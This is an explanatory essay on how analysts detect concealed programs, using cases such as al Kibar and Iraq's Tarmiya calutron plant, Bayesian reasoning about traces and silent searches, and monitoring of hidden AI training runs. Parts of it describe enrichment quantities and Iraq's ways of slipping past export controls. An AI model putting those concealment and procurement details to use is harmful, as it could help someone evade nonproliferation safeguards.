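# How Outsiders Detect a Hidden or Inaccessible Technical Program

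## Hidden programs, their traces and how to weigh them

States and companies sometimes build technical systems that outsiders cannot inspect, such as a reactor in a desert or an AI model that runs only on its maker's own computers. Outsiders still have to assess these systems, because treaties, sanctions and occasionally air strikes depend on their conclusions. They rely on indirect evidence, such as a new building, an odd purchase or an engineer who talks. Much of the practice comes from the hunt for nuclear weapons, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to the data centres that train AI.

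### Concealed and inaccessible systems

A *concealed system* is one whose existence its operator is trying to hide. An *inaccessible system* is one that outsiders know about, perhaps because the operator admits to it, but cannot examine. The Soviet Union had both. Its older uranium plants were inaccessible systems. They enriched uranium for bombs by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and by 1965 American intelligence had found them all but could not get inside any of them. The Soviet government concealed its newer method, which spins the gas in centrifuges. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, dates the pilot centrifuge plant, at Novouralsk in the Urals, to 1957 and reports that a full industrial plant was running there by 1964. In July 1964, a US National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement by the American intelligence agencies,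 called significant production by centrifuge unlikely.

The Americans had identified Novouralsk as an enrichment site, so a known place can house a concealed system. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, their scheme for policing a treaty on AI. Inspectors would have to check that operators have truthfully declared their uses of large-scale computing and that nothing undeclared is going on. For the second check, the scheme separates secret work inside known data centres from data centres that nobody has found.

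The legal scholar Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, draws a similar distinction, taken from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A deep secret is one whose existence outsiders do not suspect, while a shallow secret is one they know someone is keeping, although they do not know its content. People who know a secret exists can decide whether to investigate it. Pozen treats deep and shallow secrets as the ends of a continuum, and a secret's place on it depends on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The two types correspond closely but not exactly to concealed and inaccessible systems, because depth depends on what outsiders know, whereas concealment depends on what the operator is trying to do. A system can therefore remain concealed long after many outsiders suspect it exists.

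### Four questions

Asking whether a country has a secret program combines at least four questions: whether the program exists, how large it is, what it can do and what it is for. Evidence that settles one of them often does not help answer the others.

Syria's reactor at al Kibar, which Israel bombed in September 2007, is a good case because American officials later explained their reasoning in some detail. According to the transcript of the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the officials had information from 2001 about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they could not say what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a project in one region of eastern Syria, and a search of satellite images then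 turned up a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. The images showed its position and size but not its purpose, because the building had none of the massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling equipment that would identify a reactor from outside.

The officials settled that point with dozens of handheld photographs, acquired in the spring of 2007, that had been taken inside and outside the building during construction. They matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls against the satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building. The interior photographs showed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium.

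The officials inferred the reactor's purpose by elimination. No power lines ran from the site, so the reactor was not there to make electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. They told the president that the reactor was for weapons, but they had low confidence in that judgement and high confidence that it was a reactor. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* connects the low rating to the lack of any identifiable reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. Nobody had found a source of fuel either. The reporters in the room had trouble with the term "low confidence". The officials did believe that the reactor was for weapons, and the term meant that they had little direct evidence for this, not that they thought it was unlikely.

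Other traces also reveal some parts of a program much better than others. According to Bukharin, American analysts in 1965 had fairly good figures for the Soviet diffusion plants' electricity use, based on overhead images and a study of the power grid. But they did not know how efficiently the plants used that electricity, so their estimates of uranium output remained very uncertain. They knew of the closed city of Lesnoy by 1959 but learned only later what its workers did.

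Counting chips works in a similar way for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them and assumes that many of the rest are traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. According to the paper, hiding a site with the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, but nobody can fully rule it out.

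### The terms

A *trace* is any effect of a program that an outsider could in principle notice. A *channel* is a route by which traces reach an analyst, such as satellite images, trade records or insiders. The same trace may be easy to detect through one channel and hard to detect through another. At al Kibar, the Syrians put thin curtain walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, whose shape would otherwise have resembled Yongbyon's. This hid the shape from above, but a person at the site could still photograph it.

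*Detection probability* is the chance that a channel shows a trace if the program exists. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it shows the same trace if there is no program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under treaty, uses nearly the same pair of terms in its safeguards glossary. Its detection probability combines the chance that inspectors pick the right thing to look at with the chance that they recognise what they see. A channel that covers half the suspect sites and detects four in five of the programs at the sites it covers therefore has a detection probability of 40%. For its accounts of nuclear material, the agency generally sets the false-alarm rate low, at 1% for example, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. It can do so because it chooses the statistical threshold. Someone looking at pictures of a windowless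 building cannot set the rate this way and must estimate how often buildings with no connection to a program look the same.

The *base rate* is how common such programs are among comparable cases, before the analyst considers any trace. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Of today's roughly 190 countries, that is about one in six, one in eleven and one in nineteen, so the base rate depends heavily on what the analyst means by a program. The counts cover the whole period since the late 1930s, so these rates are far higher than the chance that a given country has a program this year. The counts also leave out any undiscovered programs, which would raise the rates.

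The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the program exists than if it does not. For a reported trace, it is the detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate. Even a striking observation is worthless as evidence if its ratio is 1.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

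The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what the analyst should believe after seeing the trace. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes how he and other CIA analysts tried out Bayes' rule on the problem of warning of an attack. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, their arrival doubles the odds of war, whatever they were before.

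Suppose that one comparable site in 100 houses a secret program, and that some trace, say an unexplained power line, turns up at 90% of the real sites and 5% of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. The same sum in whole numbers, for 10,000 sites:

| | Program | No program | Total |
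|---|---|---|---|
| Trace seen | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No trace seen | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 sites with the trace, 90 are real, or about 15%. Most people guess far higher because they focus on the 90% of real programs that show the trace. But innocent sites outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces 495 false alarms. If every real program showed the trace, the probability that a site with the trace is real would rise only to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. An analyst with a spare week should probably use it to find out how often innocent sites have such power lines.

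The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same arithmetic to the hunt for spies. Its example has 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research gives any reason to expect. If the test is set to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 people fail, and only about one in 200 of them is a spy. If the test requires stronger signs of deception, only 41 people fail and about one in 20 of them is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council advised any agencies that use such screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The same advice is sensible for most single traces of a rare program.

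The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the inputs is hard. Critics of the CIA experiment objected that no two analysts would agree on a likelihood ratio. Zlotnick reports the reply that analysts who write "possibly" and "very likely" disagree just as much, only less visibly. That reply seems right on this point, but Zlotnick also raises two harder problems.

The false-alarm rate depends on which innocent explanations are still plausible. Suppose a large country has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour and now moves troops to the border. The only believable alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1, and the most alarming report of the crisis should barely change the estimated probability of invasion. Analysts can sometimes raise the ratio by testing the innocent explanations one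 at a time. At al Kibar, the Americans considered an oil-fired power station, which would have needed fuel storage and turbines, and an irrigation or water-treatment works, which would have needed pipes leading away from the site. They found none of these features.

Reports may also be false, and analysts judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. In 1962 Cuban refugees described objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put such missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt the refugees, so their reports could not change the opinion they should have been used to test. Such an analyst counts the prior twice, first in the prior odds and again in the low rating of the source.

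### What reaches the public record

So far the analyst has seen whatever the channel picked up, but members of the public usually see only what remains after operators, witnesses, agencies and journalists have each chosen what to release.

The operators of a hidden program have the first choice over what evidence to leave for outsiders. Within weeks of the air strike on al Kibar, Syria demolished what was left, buried the site and put up a new building on top. Its president told a newspaper that the Israelis had hit a military site under construction. Keeping quiet can conceal as much as demolition. When the engineer Gernot Zippe went home from the Soviet Union and patented the centrifuge design in the West, Soviet officials regarded it as theft but did not complain, because that would have shown that they were working on centrifuges.

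Someone with access to the Syrian building took photographs inside it. The officials at the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* would not say who took them or whether another country's service had supplied them. Washington kept official silence for nearly eight months after the bombing, at first, the officials said, for fear that publicity would push Syria to retaliate. It spoke when it thought that disclosure would help in talks with North Korea. Crail points out that the CIA's unclassified reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria, though the agencies had information about the contacts throughout that period. In the autumn of 2007, the IAEA was examining satellite pictures of the bombed site without success, while the United States held the interior photographs.

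Journalists then choose what to report and leave out details. One of the officials complained that the press had misread a recent estimate on Iran, and he blamed the agencies' own wording. He said Iran had halted warhead design but continued work on missiles and the material for a bomb.

These choices change the numbers the public should use. In the power line example, suppose an agency collects the reports and publishes a third of them, true and false alike. The chance that a real program is reported publicly drops from 90% to 30%, so the absence of a report is weaker evidence against a program, but the likelihood ratio of a published report is still 18. Now suppose the agency holds back two-thirds of its true reports to protect its sources, while two-thirds of the false ones leak. The ratio falls to 9, and the probability of a program after the same published report is about 8%.

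## Working out what traces a program must leave

Before estimating how likely a channel is to show a trace, an analyst has to know which traces the program would leave. Engineering can supply much of the answer before anyone looks at a photograph, because nobody can make a weapon or an AI model without using some things up and giving others off. The method has four steps:

1. List what the program needs: materials, energy, equipment, skilled people, money and time.
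2. Work through what it does with them, stage by stage.
3. List what comes out, including waste and heat as well as the product.
4. For each item, ask who could observe it, and when.

*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, works out these traces for nuclear weapons. A state starts with uranium ore, and satellites can easily spot mines and mills. It converts the uranium chemically, then either enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor and extracts plutonium from the spent fuel. These production plants are the easiest part of a program to detect. Assembling the bomb is much less conspicuous, since almost any large building will do if the state accepts a higher risk of accidents and theft. Finished weapons leave hardly any trace. A building the size of a house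 could hold hundreds, and instruments can detect their radiation only within about 100 metres.

A program's staff can also reveal it, because any one of them might talk. South Africa's secret program built six bombs and reportedly employed 1,000 people over its life, though never more than 300 at once. The National Academies think even an experienced state would need several hundred people.

### Which traces a builder can avoid

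Some traces are physically unavoidable in any version of a program. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, while weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon. At 90% enrichment, that amount contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A tonne of natural uranium contains 7.1 kilograms, so even a perfect enrichment plant would need 3.2 tonnes. Real plants leave some of the uranium-235 behind. The National Academies' example plant recovers about half, so it would need just over six tonnes.

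Making plutonium gives off a great deal of heat. A reactor that makes 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten first weapons by the IAEA's measure, produces about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect this heat. Extracting the plutonium then releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that an operator can contain only by extreme measures, such as freezing it out of the exhaust.

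The traces a program must leave depend on where it starts. A state that already has enriched uranium can skip the mine and the enrichment plant. In August 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make one bomb quickly. An analyst therefore needs a separate list of expected traces for each starting point.

Other traces depend on the design. Electromagnetic separation needs tonnes of iron for magnets, while centrifuges need very strong, light rotors. Traces also change over time. Earthworks and transformer deliveries come long before a plant runs, and heat and radioactive waste appear only after it starts, so a site that gives off no heat may be unfinished.

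A trace that a program must leave improves the chance of detection because it should be there whenever the program exists, but it may still be common at innocent sites. Aluminium smelters also use enormous amounts of electricity, so heavy power use is weak evidence of enrichment, even where the enrichment method requires it. Particles of highly enriched uranium on a wall are much better evidence because few other activities could have put them there, but someone has to get close enough to wipe the wall to collect them.

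### Three ways to enrich uranium

Electromagnetic separation works on a beam of uranium atoms, while gaseous diffusion and centrifuges work on uranium gas. A machine charges the atoms and fires them through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a tighter curve and lands in its own collector. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) gives the distance between the two landing points in the standard design as the radius of the curve times the difference in mass, divided by the average mass. With a radius of one metre, that is 100 × 3 / 238, or 1.26 centimetres.

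The beams have to stay narrow enough to land separately, which limits how much uranium each can carry. One ampere of uranium ions running continuously for a year delivers about 78 kilograms of uranium, of which only about 0.55 kilograms is uranium-235. Gsponer and Hurni put the practical limit at about a tenth of an ampere per beam, and calculate that 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would take at least 1,000 separators, plus about 300 more for a second stage. Iraq planned to use fewer machines at Tarmiya, its first full-scale plant, by putting four beams in each large separator.

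The Tarmiya figures in the comparison below come from Davis and Kay (1992), *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, and Albright (1997), *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, both written by people who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. The centrifuge figures come from the National Academies.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Electromagnetic separation (Tarmiya, as designed) | Centrifuges |
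|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | Varies by plant | About 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium | 250 kg of highly enriched uranium |
| Size | Enormous | Main hall of 9,600 m² on a site of 800,000 m² | About 10,000 m² of floor |
| Power | Enormous, with matching heat | 175 MW substation | About 0.3 MW |
| Equipment | Porous barriers | 90 separators, with magnets, vacuum pumps and high-voltage power supplies | About 10,000 centrifuges, with special rotor materials and machine tools |
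| Routine releases | Relatively large | Relatively large | Can be extremely low |

The main hall at Tarmiya had about the same floor area as a centrifuge plant that would make nearly twenty times as much enriched uranium. The capacity of Tarmiya's substation is only an upper limit on the plant's electricity use, but even at half that capacity, Tarmiya would have needed over 5,000 times as much electricity per kilogram as the centrifuge plant.

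By these measures, electromagnetic separation looks like a very poor choice for a secret program. Its advantage was that any research laboratory could buy the parts for a separator, whereas export controls covered many of the materials and machines for centrifuges.

### How Iraq's program escaped notice

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Later that year, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and ranked electromagnetic separation first and diffusion second. They thought centrifuges were too difficult. According to Albright, they liked that the Americans had published much of the electromagnetic technology after using it in the Second World War. The machines had no high-speed moving parts, and one could break down without stopping the rest. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it idle. The scientists knew the process would be expensive and need a lot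 of labour.

Iraq built its first separators at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors. The inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection of something else, but it had never done so anywhere, and there is no record of any government asking it to do so in Iraq.

The program's buyers were careful even when buying goods that were not under export controls. *EMIS Procurement*, one of the Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks published by the Institute for Science and International Security in 2003, describes how they bought high-voltage power supplies for Tarmiya. The site needed almost 1,500, and very few companies made them. Iraq bought about 40 in small lots from seven firms and copied some of them. It told an American supplier that it wanted six for radio-frequency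 equipment and high-voltage testing. The company accepted this explanation, although five of the six had the unusually stable voltage that separators require.

Iraq also bought more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron from six European companies. It ordered magnet parts in rough form and finished them in Iraq so that the foundries would not see the final shape. It bought graphite one grade below nuclear quality to avoid export permits. The hollow copper conductors for the magnets were so specialised that the Iraqis worried about ordering them, but the Finnish supplier apparently never voiced any suspicion.

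A Yugoslav state company built Tarmiya between 1986 and 1990. The Iraqis said the site would make heavy military equipment, using machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. They took over each group of buildings as the Yugoslavs finished it and shut them out, so the builders never saw a separator. But the builders noticed that the Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult somebody else. They concluded that another company, probably West European, was supplying the technology.

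Iraq buried the power lines at Tarmiya to hide how much electricity the plant would use. The site had no visible air defences or rings of fences, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq meanwhile used the same plans to build a twin at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, which might survive if an enemy found and destroyed Tarmiya.

During the war, the Americans identified Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Davis and Kay recount that an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, after which reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. That convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed both it and its twin in large air raids, although they still did not know what Tarmiya was for.

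The first UN inspectors reached Iraq in May 1991. They could rule out centrifuges and missiles at Tarmiya, but they could not tell what the main hall was for. During their visit, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account helped the inspectors understand the hall, which had 132 one-megawatt transformers in the buildings on either side. In late June, inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying separator parts away from a military compound, and Iraq soon declared its enrichment program.

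### Were analysts looking for the wrong technology?

Within weeks, an article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) gave the usual explanation, that the nuclear powers had concentrated on the most advanced methods while Iraq went back to the first one that had worked. There is good evidence that experts had written the method off. A 1983 review of enrichment, quoted by Gsponer and Hurni, called it "no longer a viable process". Some experts still found Iraq's choice hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it. The mistake over Tarmiya also fits this explanation, since analysts saw an important building and matched it to the kinds of plant they expected.

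This explanation is incomplete, because Western agencies also missed much of Iraq's centrifuge work, even though they were looking for centrifuges and knew Iraq was trying to build them. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) lists foreign machine tools for making centrifuges among the things unknown before the war. The failure also extended beyond enrichment equipment. The Federation of American Scientists counts two nuclear targets on the American list of 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, whereas inspectors eventually found more than twenty nuclear sites. One of these, Furat, survived because planners thought it was a general industrial plant, according to the Reuters report *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

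Politics may have contributed. The United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran, and Albright wrote in 1993 that Western governments had not aggressively pursued leads on the nuclear program.

Gsponer and Hurni go further and suspect that the agencies knew about the separators all along but kept quiet until they had a case for using force. Gsponer says he learned of Iraq's interest in an industrial-scale plant in 1979, through CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. That suggests there was a clue to find, but it does not show that any intelligence agency found it. A government that knew what Tarmiya was is unlikely to have left the first attack to a diverted plane. Hawkins (1993) also admits in *Déjà vu all over again* that the size of the program was unknown when Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory where he worked, helped to assess it in 1990. The admission is probably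 true, since it embarrasses the laboratory that published it.

The experts who dismissed electromagnetic separation were also partly right that it would work poorly. Davis and Kay fault them for ignoring how modern computer controls could improve the machines, and put Tarmiya's potential output at 15 to 30 kilograms a year. Albright later studied the program's monthly reports and found that the eight separators at Tarmiya reached only about 5% of their design output in their best month. The program made about 1.3 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in total, and almost no highly enriched uranium. The experts were wrong to assume that Iraq would not try an inefficient method, because Iraq cared more about what its engineers could build and its buyers could get.

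Even analysts with the right method on their list might not have found the plant. Only eight of the ninety planned separators were installed at Tarmiya before the war, so it cannot have been using anything near its full design power. The remaining traces were the buildings and the purchases. Davis and Kay leave open whether purchases on that scale should have made the agencies suspicious.

### A large AI training run

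Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust its internal numbers. That amount is roughly the number of chips, times the speed each achieves in practice, times how long they run. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

An Nvidia H100 chip can draw up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. Over three months they consume about 15 gigawatt-hours, nearly all of which turns into heat. With a quarter of the chips, a developer could do the same computation in a year on less than 2 megawatts. The total energy would be the same, but people would have four times as long to notice the program or talk about it.

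| What the run needs or produces | Possible trace | Who could observe it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders and shipments | Manufacturers, dealers, customs officers | Mostly before the run |
| Power | Substations, grid connections, generators | Utilities, satellite analysts | From construction onwards |
| Cooling | Chillers, warm exhaust | Neighbours, satellite analysts | Equipment during construction, heat during the run |
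| Staff | Recruitment, people changing jobs | Colleagues, recruiters | Throughout |
| Finance | Loans, investment, budget entries | Lenders, auditors | Often before construction |
| Later products | A new model or an unexplained ability | Users, competitors | Afterwards, if at all |

A hidden AI program needs chips, power and cooling, but ordinary data centres need power and cooling too. Even a building known to be full of AI chips may be used to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably distinguish these uses if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise its work. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies are involved in making the chips.

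The finished model is a file. Like a stored bomb, it gives an outside observer very little to detect until somebody uses it.

### Why a list of expected traces ages

If an agency investigated every unexplained site that can draw more than 10 megawatts, it would include Tarmiya, which could draw seventeen times that much. But it would miss the centrifuge plant in the comparison, which would draw far less than 10 megawatts while enriching enough uranium for ten bombs a year. The Soviet Union's move from diffusion to centrifuges also made electricity use a much poorer guide to how much uranium a plant could enrich.

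A program can be made smaller without changing the type of machine it uses. Albright estimates that if Iraq had fed its separators with low-enriched uranium, about a third of the number planned for Tarmiya could have made enough material for roughly one weapon a year. He thinks a carefully planned plant of that size would be difficult to detect without intrusive inspections.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, a result that took 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years. The largest training runs might still grow, because developers can use the freed chips to train more capable models. An analyst looking for the world's most powerful system could therefore still search for very large sites, but one looking for a system just capable enough to be dangerous would have to look for smaller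 sites over time.

Developers may also spread a training run across several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. There would be no single huge building to find, but the sites would have to keep exchanging large amounts of data during training, which would leave a different trace. They expect unrestricted companies to keep using a few large data centres, and anyone breaking a treaty to scatter the work. A list of traces based on how companies train models openly could therefore be wrong for the programs that most need finding.

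Analysts who rule out old methods may miss a program that uses them. In 2005, fourteen years after the discoveries in Iraq, the National Academies called it "highly unlikely" that a state would secretly use diffusion or electromagnetic separation, unless it could not develop or acquire centrifuges. Iraq had been in that position in 1981. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) provides one way to check such judgements. It lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012, with the process each used and whether the state may have built it in secret. It can include only plants that somebody eventually discovered, so it is probably least complete for small, recent ones.

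## What it shows when a search finds nothing

An analyst who lists the traces of a program and looks for them will often find none. In June 2002, when nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told reporters in Brussels that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence". The astronomer Carl Sagan had used the same saying about intelligent life on other planets. The saying is true in the sense that a failed search cannot prove that something is absent, but the failure should usually still change anyone's estimate of whether it exists.

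### The likelihood ratio of silence

When a search turns up nothing, the likelihood ratio compares the two chances of finding nothing:

**likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − detection probability) / (1 − false-alarm rate)**

Silence here means only that a search found no trace. When a party that could have spoken stays quiet, its motives matter too.

Suppose an analyst gives a site a 10% chance of housing a program, then searches it by a method with an 80% detection probability and a 2% false-alarm rate. The search would miss a real program 20% of the time and would find nothing 98% of the time at a site without one. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds of a program by 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2. This lowers them from 1:9 to about 1:44, a probability of about 2%. If the operator hides the program well enough to cut the detection probability to 20%, the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.98, or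 about 0.8, and the probability falls only to about 8%.

The same sum for other detection probabilities, with the prior and the false-alarm rate unchanged:

| Detection probability | Ratio of silence | Probability of a program if the search finds nothing | Probability of a program if it finds a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.2% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 5.4% | 74% |
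| 20% | 0.82 | 8.3% | 53% |
| 2% | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

A search with a mediocre chance of detecting a program can still make an important discovery, but its failure to find anything gives very little reassurance. Lowering the detection probability from 95% to 50% reduces the probability that the program exists after a find by only ten points, but raises the probability after a failure ninefold. The false-alarm rate matters much more after a find than after a failure. If it were 10% instead of 2%, the 80% search would still leave a probability of about 2% after finding nothing, but a trace would raise the probability only to 47%. Someone weighing a failed search should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating whether it would have found the program, and needs only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

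The analyst's confidence after a failed search may also come more from the base rate than from the search. After a search with an 80% chance of detection finds nothing, the analyst is 98% sure that the site has no hidden program, but was already 90% sure beforehand.

### What counts as a search

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves that a failed search lowers the probability that the thing sought exists if three conditions hold. The searcher must not already be certain that the thing exists. The trace being searched for must be more likely if the thing exists than if it does not. The searcher must also consider everything else that is known.

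The third condition matters most for hidden programs. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around his cabin. Normally, clean snow is evidence that no bear has visited. But suppose a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. The snow will then be clean whether or not a bear came, so the ratio is 1 and clean snow is not evidence either way.

The operator of a concealed system tries to hide the evidence a search would find, but usually can't hide all of it. Iraq buried the power lines at Tarmiya but could not bury the main hall. A search that finds nothing is therefore still some evidence that no program exists, unless concealment has lowered the probability of detection to the false-alarm rate. An analyst who thinks an operator has achieved this should be able to explain how.

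The proof also requires that somebody has looked, because someone who never looks will find nothing whether or not the program exists. Stephens counts Iraq as a place where inspectors had searched, and concludes that Rumsfeld was wrong. But when Rumsfeld spoke in June 2002, there had been no recent inspections to learn from. United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. His saying was much harder to defend by March 2003, when the inspectors had been back for months.

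A search for the wrong thing provides little more evidence than no search. The IAEA inspectors who visited Tuwaitha were there to check declared material. They had almost no chance of finding a separator in another building, so the fact that they found none was almost no evidence that none existed.

Stephens shows the direction in which finding nothing changes a probability, but not the size of the change. The philosopher Elliott Sober examines the size in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using gaps in the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, forms intermediate between them must once have lived, whereas if they don't, such forms may or may not have existed. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore evidence for separate ancestry, but Sober argues that it is very weak evidence, because so few animals leave fossils that anyone finds.

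Suppose, using invented figures, that intermediates certainly existed under common ancestry but had only a 50% chance of existing under separate ancestry, and that if they existed, there is a 1% chance that someone would have found one by now. The chance of having found nothing is then 99% under common ancestry and 99.5% under separate ancestry. Finding nothing therefore multiplies the odds of common ancestry by about 0.995, while finding a single intermediate fossil would double them.

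Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If the mesh is wide, a catch with no small fish provides no evidence about whether the lake contains any. A search for sites with a heavy power supply has the same limitation. If it finds nothing, another plant like Tarmiya becomes much less likely, but the probability of a centrifuge plant hardly changes, so "We found no enrichment program" is a misleading summary.

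### Noticed, recorded and found

For most hidden programs nobody has measured the detection probability, so the analyst has to build it from parts. Historians face the same problem when they argue that an event did not happen because no surviving document mentions it. The philosopher Timothy McGrew, in *The Argument from Silence* (2014), breaks the problem into three questions, which Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, sets out and extends. If the event had happened, how likely is it that the writer would have noticed it? Having noticed it, how likely is the writer to have recorded it? And how likely is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know of it? The answers multiply:

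**chance of a known record = P(noticed) × P(recorded, if noticed) × P(survived and found, if recorded)**

This example assumes even odds that the event happened. If each of the three chances is 90%, their product is 73%, and finding nothing raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, the product is only 30% and the probability rises only to 59%, so finding nothing is very weak evidence even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

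Hidden programs complicate each step of a search. People may see part of a program without noticing what matters, as American analysts did at Novouralsk and Yugoslav builders did at Tarmiya.

People who notice signs of a program may keep them to themselves. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how likely these particular witnesses were to speak once they had noticed. They are seldom typical, since many are employees the operator has vetted or suppliers who could lose a contract. Iraq's Finnish supplier of copper conductors apparently raised no alarm.

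The third chance, that a record reaches the person searching for it, depends on fires, damp and copyists in ancient history, but mainly on secrecy for a current program. In the autumn of 2007, photographs of the inside of Syria's al Kibar reactor existed, but the public had not seen them. An outsider who argued then that Syria had no reactor because no evidence had appeared would have been right to expect a witness and a record, but wrong to expect the record to be public.

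Suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of noticing a program and a 50% chance of reporting it if they do, and half of those reports reach the analyst. The analyst then has a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) of hearing about a program that exists. If the analyst thought the program had a 10% probability of existing and then hears nothing, that probability should fall to about 8%. An analyst who asks only whether somebody would have noticed will use 80% instead of 20%, and will wrongly lower the probability to about 2%.

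Each extra link in the chain weakens the argument. Milstead's main example is the Victorian writer Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who did not mention Papias referring to those Gospels, rather than on Papias's own writings. Papias therefore had to notice the Gospels and record them, and his record had to survive. Eusebius then had to notice and record what Papias wrote, and that record had to survive too. The chance of all six steps happening is about 74% if each has a 95% chance, but under 5% if each has a 60% chance. A newspaper reader who has seen nothing about a secret program is often in Cassels's position, because an intelligence agency has to learn of the program and let the information out before a reporter can find it and print it.

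McGrew's product gives the chance of detection by one route, so the total chance across all routes can only be higher. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one will produce evidence. A large program with many suppliers and hundreds of staff offers far more than five routes, but they are rarely independent. Five satellites that photograph the same roof reveal little more than one would, and a single secrecy rule can keep five good reports from the public.

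In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) approach the problem by considering how complete the record is, which philosophers call epistemic closure. A railway timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if a station is missing, the train almost certainly does not stop there. A newspaper archive is not a complete record, especially of secret treaties, so failing to find a treaty there is weaker evidence that none exists.

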